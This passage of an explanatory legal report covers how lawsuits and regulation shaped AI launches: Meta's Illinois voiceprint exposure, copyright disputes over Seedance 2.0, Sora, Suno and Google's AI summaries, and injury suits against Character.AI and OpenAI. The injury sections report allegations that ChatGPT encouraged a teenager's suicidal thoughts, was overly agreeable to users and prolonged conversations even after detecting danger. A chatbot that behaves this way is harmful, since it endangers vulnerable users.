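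If a court accepts this argument, Meta could owe five times as much, because its violations would count as intentional or reckless. For a hypothetical 100,000 people with one violation each, damages would rise from $100 million to $500 million. Withholding a feature from a state can therefore increase a company's liability for anything else it does with residents' data.

Withholding the translation feature from Illinois and Texas is weaker evidence than the claimants suggest. Meta withdrew its augmented-reality effects from the same two states while insisting that neither law applied, so it can plausibly say that it was again avoiding lawsuits without conceding that the laws applied. The feature also came after the models, which date from 2023, so its exclusion is weak evidence of what Meta knew when it trained them. The Audiobox demonstration would support the claimants better. Meta closed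 the demonstration to Illinois on the day it released a model trained on podcasts and audiobooks, so somebody at Meta had probably considered BIPA by then.

The complaint also overstates how much Meta had paid in biometric settlements by the summer of 2023. It claims the total was more than $2 billion, but $1.4 billion of that was the Texas settlement of 2024.

Besides damages, the claimants want the court to order Meta to identify its sources of voice data and destroy the claimants' voiceprints. They also want Meta to destroy the models and the products built on them, or retrain the models without the disputed recordings. BIPA lets a court grant an injunction it considers appropriate but does not mention AI models, so it is unclear whether a judge would order this. Retraining could cost Meta more than the damages. Even if the claimants won everything they asked for, some copies would stay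 in circulation, because Meta has published parts of two of the models.

Meta called the claim incorrect and said it gives people information about how it uses their data, according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). At the end of July, Meta asked the judge, Steven Seeger, to dismiss the suit, arguing that nothing supports the allegation that it used the claimants' recordings (Shopifreaks, *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors’ AI training suits*, 2026). That defence works best while outsiders can't find out what Meta trained on. There is no reported ruling on the motion, and the allegations in all nine suits were still unproven when Yelovets reviewed them on 20 October in *When a voice becomes data*.

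### What counts as a voiceprint

An older case, *Delgado v. Meta*, may settle the main legal question first. An Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting her voiceprint. In June 2026 a federal judge in California refused to end the case because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*). *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concludes that companies face a real risk of litigation if they could identify people from voice data, even if they never do.

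Meta then asked to appeal immediately. It wants a higher court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint merely because the company has the technology to turn it into identifying data, according to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). If the court says yes, almost any company with voice recordings and modern software would need the speakers' written consent. Otherwise, the claimants in *Marin* would have to show that training itself produces something that can identify them.

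Meta has done better under California law. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a voiceprint suit there because the claimant had authorised Meta's use of his voice data, while a separate BIPA case continued (Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). The claimants and facts differ, so this comparison is less exact than the one between product launches. Still, permission that satisfies a court in California may not be enough in Illinois, where the law requires a signed release for a stated purpose.

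Meta has also tried a much broader defence, in an Illinois suit over the use of Facebook and Instagram users' faces to train AI. It argues that the claimants can't show it used their photographs, and that owning a financial services subsidiary exempts it from BIPA altogether (Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*). The Act does exempt financial institutions and their affiliates if they are subject to a federal financial privacy law. If courts accept Meta's reading, BIPA would no longer give it a reason to withhold anything from Illinois, and other technology companies with a payments business could try the same argument. Meta was apparently still excluding the state from voice translation in May, which suggests its lawyers weren't relying on this exemption.

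### People in the training data

Withholding a feature prevents suits by the people who would have used it, but it doesn't help those whose faces or voices were used to train the model. If Meta trained its voice translation model on a Chicago narrator's audiobooks, the narrator gains nothing when Meta withholds the feature in Illinois, because the same model is still used in other states.

Meta could protect the narrator only by asking permission or leaving the recordings out. Loevy & Loevy point out that Meta signed contracts in 2024 with Judi Dench, John Cena and three other performers whose voices its assistant uses. But five celebrities are easy to find, and they would certainly notice an imitation and could afford to sue. Contacting millions of speakers is far harder, and the claimants themselves say it would have limited the speed and scale of Meta's work.

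BIPA has improved companies' behaviour more where consent is easy to get. Most of the thousands of suits under the Act involved employers that scanned workers' fingerprints in time clocks, and an employer can get consent by having each worker sign a form. Meisel reports that companies adopted policies to comply and that lawyers began to run out of claimants. Facebook also changed its face recognition while the Illinois suit was under way. In 2019 it introduced a setting that was off by default, and in 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down, which protected people well beyond Illinois.

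The claims over training may depend on where the conduct took place, because Illinois courts generally apply a state statute only to conduct that occurs mainly in Illinois. Yelovets lists this among the open questions in the voice suits. The claimants emphasise that they made their recordings in Illinois, while Meta could reply that it trained its models elsewhere. If judges agree with Meta, a company could avoid most of its exposure under BIPA by excluding Illinois users, and residents whose voices it used for training would have no BIPA claim.

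## Copyright claims and delayed or restricted launches

A company that withholds a voice feature from Illinois may still face legal claims over the Illinois recordings it trained on. Copyright owners can likewise object that a developer copied their works to train a model, or that the finished model produces something too close to those works, such as a video of SpongeBob. A company can address complaints about output by changing the product before launch or soon after, but complaints about training are much harder to resolve.

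### Training claims and output claims

To train a model, a developer first copies works onto its computers. In the United States this infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies. Developers rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, called Anthropic's training on books "quintessentially transformative" (Fortune, 2026), which favours fair use. Anthropic still settled that September for $1.5 billion, because the case also covered books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Sony and Warner, which have since sued Anthropic over songs, complain that it regards that sum as "just the cost of doing business".

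The way a developer obtains works can also be unlawful in itself. Section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a work, and the Act sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) explains that the Act doesn't forbid bypassing technology that only prevents copying. Suits over recordings taken from YouTube therefore depend partly on whether YouTube's encryption controls access or only prevents copying.

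For an output claim, a court compares what the model produced with the original. Courts have not settled whether the company or the user who typed the prompt is responsible. In December 2025 a federal judge let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI contributes to infringement by its users. Ziff Davis had plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew or should have known about the infringement, according to another case note by Loeb & Loeb (2026).

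Filters address only the claim that a model's outputs infringe copyright. By checking prompts and results, they can stop SpongeBob from appearing, but they don't change the model or undo the copying the developer did to train it. Filters may help a fair use defence a little, since a model that can't reproduce the originals does less damage to their market. They also remove evidence, because when developers keep their training data secret, an accurate SpongeBob is one of the few signs outsiders have that the data included SpongeBob cartoons.

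Withholding a product also does less to limit damages for a training claim than for a biometric one. Its main effect is to make a suit less likely. Damages under BIPA grow with the number of people whose data a company collects, while copyright's statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed. US law allows one award per work, however often the defendant infringed it. A developer that has copied 10,000 films without permission therefore faces the same range of statutory damages for them whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

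US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad, so a company that trained its model in another country would face more US legal risk from the videos it delivers to Americans than from the training. It can avoid the risk from those videos by blocking American users.

### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, according to Screen Daily. The launch was a limited test in China, but clips soon spread abroad, including one of a fight between likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. On the day of the launch, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using American works without permission "on a massive scale".

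ByteDance changed the product within three days. On 15 February, an executive at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, announced that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). The studios were not satisfied, and five of them (Netflix, Disney, Sony Pictures, Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery) sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. The MPA sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

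The studios objected to both the model's videos and its training. The MPA's letter focused on videos that closely copied its members' characters. According to TechNode, Disney accused ByteDance of using those characters to train and power the model. ArcaMax reported that Warner Bros. also objected to the training.

On 16 March, Caixin confirmed with sources close to ByteDance that the company had paused the global release of Seedance 2.0 amid the copyright disputes. ByteDance did not respond to Caixin's request for comment, so the reason for the pause rests on those sources. In a letter the next day, two US senators demanded that ByteDance shut the model down and remove unlicensed works from its data (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026).

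The pause was short. *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), from ByteDance's video-editing app CapCut, gives the release dates.

| Date in 2026 | Where CapCut offered Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Before 25 March | Some paying users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 March | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
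| 28 March | Further countries in those regions, and the first in Europe |
| 31 March | Japan |
| 7 April | United States |

ByteDance had met strong opposition in the last two countries to get the model. The day after the Chinese launch, a Japanese minister promised an investigation, and on 26 February the minister confirmed that the authorities had asked for changes. Americans got the model 54 days after the Chinese launch and, unusually, later than Europeans.

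CapCut launched the model with several safeguards:

- a block on making videos from pictures or footage that contain real faces
- filters against unauthorised use of characters and other protected material, with reporting by users and rights holders
- an invisible watermark that lets CapCut trace a video after someone has shared or altered it elsewhere
- testing by its own safety and intellectual property teams together with an outside company that tried to defeat the protections

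CapCut also still puts a visible label on AI-generated videos. The face block is the firmest of these measures because it removes an ability altogether. CapCut published no figures on how often the character filters fail. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter noted in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* that it was unclear whether the safeguards covered videos made through other companies that offer the model.

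A shortage of computing power might also explain the slow release. Generating video is expensive. One outside provider charged $0.30 per second, or $4.50 for the longest clip allowed. ByteDance had begun selling the model to business customers in China in early March, which would have used some of its capacity. The company also limited CapCut's release to paying users and warned Americans that the model might take time to reach everyone.

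Scarce computing power explains those limits well, but it doesn't explain the face block, which saves little or no computing power. The shortage could explain why ByteDance left a market as large as the United States until last, though its capacity probably didn't grow much in the 13 days after 25 March. Caixin's sources also linked the pause to copyright. Most likely, the studios' threats caused the pause and affected the order of countries, while the cost of computing kept the release small.

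ByteDance entered the United States without settling with the studios, apparently considering the remaining risk acceptable once the filters were in place. The two sides reached an agreement four months later, on 17 August. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes a shared framework for guardrails on Seedance and on Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. ByteDance told Reuters that newer versions had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

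eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) reports that the agreement doesn't resolve the dispute over training data, licensing or payment, and that the two sides haven't disclosed which safeguards it requires. The studios got better control over what users can make, the most visible part of their complaint, while ByteDance kept a model whose training data it has never disclosed.

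Three operators of YouTube channels are also suing ByteDance, which they accuse of scraping millions of videos to train its text-to-video models. Their only claim, as ByteDance (2026) emphasised when it asked the court to dismiss the case, is that it bypassed YouTube's protections. A character filter would not be a defence to that claim. On 2 October Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the case, finding it plausible that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of the protections (Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). The suit names earlier models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026), so it may not settle anything about Seedance.

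### Sora 2

OpenAI had also launched a video generator first and restricted it afterwards. When it released Sora 2 with a new app on 30 September 2025, rights holders who didn't want their characters in users' videos had to ask OpenAI to exclude them. But OpenAI required real people's permission from the start to use their faces. Users promptly made videos of Pikachu and SpongeBob with fake versions of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a press report reproduced by Currier (2025).

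Altman reversed the rule for characters on 3 October. In *Sora update #1*, he promised rights holders more detailed control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid all use of a character. He also planned to share revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to be used, and warned that some videos would get past the controls.

Altman attributed the change to feedback from users and rights holders, many of whom he described as excited about "interactive fan fiction". He didn't mention lawsuits, so the legal cause is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since OpenAI would have had little reason to restrict a feature its users enjoyed if it had not feared infringement claims. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had discussed the issue at length before launch, so it evidently knew the objections when it chose the looser rule. The app reached the top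 of the download charts before the stricter rule took effect.

In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Caixin. An opt-in rule makes such a deal possible, because a studio has less to sell if users can generate its characters without its permission.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and the API was due to follow on 24 September (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). Copyright was probably not the main reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* cites reports that the service cost about $1 million a day while its daily users had fallen from about a million to under 500,000. The limits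 on characters may have driven some of those users away, but that is a guess.

Neither the reversal nor the closure settled whether OpenAI could legally train Sora on copyrighted work. Altman's post dealt only with what users could generate. Shutting down the service stops new infringing videos but doesn't undo earlier copying. OpenAI also kept Sora's research team to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

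### Suno and Udio

Record companies have got much further than film studios with their claims over AI training. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs from written prompts, for training on their recordings without permission. Some of those claims have ended in licences.

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled in October 2025 and licensed |
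| Warner | Settled in November 2025 and licensed | Licensed |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

The deals restricted what customers could do with their songs. Udio adopted what Universal calls a "walled garden", in which users can't download AI-generated music or distribute it elsewhere (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026)). Suno resisted that model and accepted milder limits. According to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, its free users can play and share songs but not download them, and paying users can buy more downloads once they reach a monthly limit.

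A download limit restricts how much machine-made music reaches streaming services, where it would compete with the record companies' own music, but it doesn't prevent a song from resembling someone else's. It reduces what the service offers, which mostly burdens customers, including those whose songs resemble nobody else's.

On 9 September 2026, Suno also launched v6, developed with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, and retired its older models. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, without recordings from Universal or Sony, and would share revenue with its partners. This is a bigger change than any filter because it changes the training data. Brody also called v6 better than its predecessors, which makes it harder to argue that a good music model needs the disputed recordings.

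Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that v6 incorporates lessons from the earlier models, including users' preferences. Suno learns these by generating two versions of a song and recording which one the user prefers. If the older models made those songs, something they had learned from unlicensed recordings could have carried over to v6, even though no such recording was in the new training data. It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give this.

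New training data doesn't cancel liability for the old copying. On 1 September Suno admitted in a court filing that it had used a downloading tool to obtain training audio from YouTube. A week earlier, with Judge F. Dennis Saylor's permission, the record companies had added a claim that this bypassed YouTube's protections. Saylor didn't let them add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*). On 18 September they filed a second suit over 60,202 recordings instead, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

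Damages in the second suit would be about $45 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per work, and about $9 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. Investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June. A company facing that range has a strong reason to buy licences, and the record companies have a reason to sell them because they can't collect $9 billion from Suno, as in Shavell's argument about defendants who can't pay. ByteDance is much richer, and the studios had only threatened to sue it, which may partly explain why it changed its filters but, as far as outsiders know, not its training data.

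Suno wants the court to pause the second case until it decides in the first whether the training was fair use. Motions on that question are not due until June 2027, three years after the original complaint (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). Suno will therefore have retired the disputed models long before a judge rules on them.

The Warner deal hasn't discouraged other claimants. In July, a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. In August, the music publisher Round Hill sued for damages that it says could exceed $1 billion, and said it didn't intend to settle. Owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music followed in November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). Udio faces similar claims from Sony, which filed a second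 suit in July over 30,117 recordings (Music Business Worldwide, *Sony Music sues Udio again*). Music ownership is so divided that a start-up can license music from most of the largest companies and still face ruinous claims from other owners.

### Google's AI summaries in France

A copyright-related delay in France lasted much longer than Seedance's delay in the United States. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the usual search links and draw partly on news articles. In March 2025, Google launched them in nine European countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, but not in France. It launched them in France sixteen months later, on 22 July 2026, together with AI Mode, a conversational form of search (PPC Land (2026)).

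French law gives newspapers and news agencies a "neighbouring right", similar to copyright, to be paid when online platforms reuse their content. The right comes from a 2019 EU directive that also binds eight of the nine countries, all but Switzerland, so the directive alone can't explain the difference. France has enforced the right much more aggressively. Its competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Google €500 million in 2021 and €250 million in 2024, and made binding Google's promises to negotiate in good faith, inform publishers and treat them equally. The Autorité de la concurrence (2024) imposed the second fine partly because Google hadn't told publishers that its chatbot Bard used their content.

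Google explained the delay only after it had ended. *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that the head of Google France, Sébastien Missoffe, told AFP that regulatory hurdles had kept the features out and that Google believed it had cleared them, but it doesn't quote him naming a law. In a statement published by their trade body GESTE (2026), publishers' groups said Google's promises to the competition authority had very probably delayed the launch by several months. These statements and the comparison between countries are good evidence of a legal cause, but they don't prove that the neighbouring right explains all sixteen months.

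Publishers got some concessions. Google wrote to them in early July that the summaries would count towards their payments. Two days before the launch, it published documentation for a setting that lets a website opt out of both features without losing its place in ordinary search. But Google had created that setting in response to a British regulator's order, not because of French law. The setting applies to an entire site, so a newspaper can't exclude only its investigations.

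An alliance of nearly 300 newspapers complained to the competition authority on 11 August. It objected that Google had launched its AI summaries first and offered only to update existing licences, and that publishers who refused would lose visibility (PPC Land, 2026). The alliance cited an estimate by the French media regulator that AI summaries cost websites 33% to 38% of their traffic. A randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users found a similar effect, a 39.8% fall in clicks to outside sites. Google replied that it had adjusted its payments to account for the summaries and that publishers could choose whether to appear in them (Duchêne, 2026, *Google AI summaries*).

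This dispute is mainly about output, which is only partly licensed because the two sides disagree about whether their existing contracts can cover it. The complaint about training is also unresolved. The new setting doesn't stop Google from training models on a newspaper's articles, and publishers have to use a separate control to refuse that. An EU investigation opened in December 2025 covers both training and output. The French authority can act more quickly if it decides only whether Google negotiated properly before the launch, without ruling on whether the neighbouring right covers a summary in new words. Google's promises expire in July 2027, so the publishers have less than a year to use them.

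## Suits over harm to chatbot users

Families whose relatives died after long conversations with a chatbot claim that the company designed a dangerous product and released it too early. A jury would usually set the damages for each death or injury, so companies have little basis for estimating what they might owe.

### Defective design, missing warnings and negligence

Most of these suits use injury law much older than chatbots. A design is defective if it makes a product unreasonably dangerous even when the product works as intended. A company fails to warn if it doesn't tell users, or the parents of young users, about a danger it knew or should have known about. It can also be negligent, for example by launching a model after too little testing.

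In a memorandum for the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers for injured users and bereaved families list the features of ChatGPT they consider defective. These features include its lasting memory of personal details, its human-like mannerisms, its readiness to agree with users, and the way it prolongs conversations. Many people enjoy them, so a court can't treat them as simple malfunctions.

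The families' cases are much easier to win if ChatGPT is legally a product, because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In California, a family that shows the design caused the injury can also make the company prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

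By Shavell's reasoning, strict liability gives a chatbot company a reason to turn away the users most likely to be harmed, such as children.

The companies' other main defence is the First Amendment, which protects speech in the United States. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a company can ask a judge to dismiss claims that depend on what the chatbot wrote. American courts have rejected similar claims against the makers of violent video games and films. The defence is weaker against a complaint that an app never checked a child's age.

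### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Sewell had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where people talk to imitations of fictional characters and other personalities. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed their model in a $2.7 billion deal.

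In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed Garcia's claim for emotional distress but let all her other claims proceed. Her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), decided only whether the suit could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate. The criticism has some merit, because users plainly read the replies as meaningful language. But Conway left the question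 open, and a fuller argument could have changed her mind later in the case.

In deciding whether product liability law applied, the judge separated the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. Garcia could use that law to sue over the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems, and over the programming of characters to imitate human mannerisms, but not over the ideas themselves. This distinction gives companies a reason to change the app around a model, which is usually easier than changing what the model has learned.

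Conway also found that Character Technologies owed its users a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She cited allegations that Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. In 2021 Google had refused to let the two founders release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. One company's reasons for withholding a model can therefore become evidence against whoever releases a similar one. Google was also a defendant in this case.

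The case had reached discovery when it settled in January 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms. The settlement left other developers nearly as unsure of the law as before, because no higher court would review Conway's order, which doesn't bind other judges.

By then, Character Technologies had stopped minors from using its main feature, open-ended chat. It announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose access to it by 25 November, and limited them to two hours of chat a day until then. They could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and didn't mention the lawsuits.

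Like Meta's exclusion of Illinois, this restriction reduces what the company offers, but to an age group instead of a state. The company could do this without losing many users because, by its own count, minors made up less than a tenth of them. The restriction probably protects children better than a filter would, as long as the company can tell which users are children.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

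The family wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts, and automatically end conversations about self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI published, on the day of the suit, a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

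In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their behaviour and applying stricter settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age. OpenAI met the family's demands only in part, because parental controls protect only children whose parents set them up, and predicting a user's age is a weaker safeguard than verifying it.

A later suit suggests that the changes left serious gaps. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended a conversation about suicide nor alerted emergency services, The San Francisco Focal reports. No court has tested this allegation.

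In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors. It also said that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. That figure supports OpenAI's claim that a safeguard existed, but it also shows how often the system detected danger and continued the conversation.

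On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines opposed it. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that lawyers expected 50 or more in litigation that could last years. On 1 December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. Joint management saves OpenAI from arguing the same point dozens of times, but one unfavourable ruling could now affect every case.

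### What the dates show

| Date | Lawsuit, hearing or law | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds prompts that direct users to a crisis line |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI lists planned safeguards |
| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the US Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction |
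| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors |
| November 2025 | New York's companion chatbot law takes effect, and seven more suits reach OpenAI | Character.AI's restriction takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect, and Garcia settles | OpenAI begins age prediction |
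| February 2026 | Murphy combines the suits against OpenAI | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

The companies announced safeguards so soon after being sued that the timing was probably not a coincidence. But a separate model for teenagers takes more than a few days to build, so the suits probably affected when the companies announced such work more than when they started it.

The companies faced other pressures around the same time as the lawsuits. On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children. In September the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about safety. They were reviewing its corporate restructuring at the time, which gave them more immediate power over the company than a jury had. On 28 October two senators proposed banning companion chatbots for minors, and Character.AI announced its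 own restriction the next day.

Press coverage could also be enough to make a company restrict its chatbots, even without an injury suit. Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in late August 2025 after a Reuters investigation and a senator's inquiry.

The lawsuits added to these other pressures, since reporters covered them and the parents described the same events to the Senate. The order of events therefore suggests that the suits helped bring about the changes, but it can't show that the companies would have done less without them. The companies changed their products nationwide, so states can't be compared here as Illinois and Indiana were.

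New statutes will make the causes even harder to separate. Alston & Bird list eight states with laws on companion or conversational chatbots. Three of these laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and three more on 1 July 2027. Washington and Oregon will let people sue for harm caused by a companion chatbot. California already does, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

Improving a product after a lawsuit can carry a legal risk. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective. California's supreme court has allowed this in strict liability cases since 1974. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could therefore show a jury the parental controls as evidence that OpenAI could have added them sooner. OpenAI introduced the controls anyway, which suggests that the pressure to act mattered more to it than this risk.

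### Adult mode and GPT-4o

All of the safeguards above came after launch. ChatGPT's adult mode is the clearest case of a feature that OpenAI held back before launch. On 14 October 2025 Altman promised that verified adults could generate erotica from December. In December OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, saying it wanted to improve age prediction. In March it postponed adult mode again to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely, and the company said it wanted more research on the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment.

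Lawsuits are not among these reasons, so a legal cause is an inference. It is plausible for the first delay, because any child the system mistook for an adult could become a claimant. The March decisions have another good explanation, which is that OpenAI was cutting side projects at the time. It announced the closure of Sora the same week that it shelved adult mode.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the suits, from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models included what people liked about it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people, some of whom protested.

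OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o before the Raines sued, so the suits can't explain its original plan. It removed the model when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because they complained. Removing a model that claimants call defective does limit future claims, and the suits may have made OpenAI more willing to disappoint those customers when it removed the model again.

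### Testing time as courtroom evidence

The Raines allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the claimants say Altman chose 13 May 2024 because Google planned to present its Gemini model the next day. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another claimant alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. The complaint quotes an employee as saying that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

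That quotation comes from a *Washington Post* report of July 2024, more than a year before the Raines sued. OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

A short test period is damaging evidence because jurors can understand it without knowing how a language model works. It is weaker evidence of what caused a death. The *Post* described tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons, and more time for those tests might have revealed nothing about suicidal users. The Raines argue that OpenAI tested mostly with isolated prompts, although the danger lay in long conversations. Tech Policy Press explains that they base this criticism on OpenAI's own safety report for GPT-5. If they are right, repeating the same tests for months would not have helped.

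Adam Raine died 11 months after GPT-4o launched, and OpenAI had updated the model several times by then. What the company learned from users during those months may matter more than what it did in the week before release.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, also said that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, quit over the launch. Gizmodo notes that Sutskever left a day after it. The timing alone is weak evidence for Edelson's claim, since Sutskever had tried to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier.

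### Longer testing or fewer records

Longer testing is worthwhile if it reduces expected damages by more than it costs. To use invented figures, suppose another week of testing costs a company $20 million in lost sales, and the company faces 25 similar suits worth $10 million each. The extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing each suit by more than 8 percentage points. With 50 suits, the threshold falls to 4 points. The growing number of claims could therefore affect future launches even before any of them reaches a jury.

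OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 in September 2026 over stated concerns about hacking and unauthorised actions. Those concerns differ from the ones in the injury suits, so the delays, though consistent with more caution, are poor evidence that the suits changed anything.

Testing can also increase a company's legal risk. If the company finds a danger and launches anyway, the test report helps claimants prove that it knew. A company that never ran the test has no such report, but it will look careless if a jury learns that the test was an obvious one. Companies therefore have an incentive to run the tests a jury would expect and to avoid open-ended searches for new problems, or to conduct those searches through lawyers so that the results may stay confidential.

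Keeping fewer written records would have helped OpenAI only a little so far. The Lines complaint relies heavily on a departing safety researcher's public statement, an employee's remark to a newspaper, and Sutskever's written record of Altman's conduct. Only the last was an internal document. Discovery could make internal documents more important, since Edelson expects to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release. Employees who read about these cases may well raise future objections by telephone instead of in writing.

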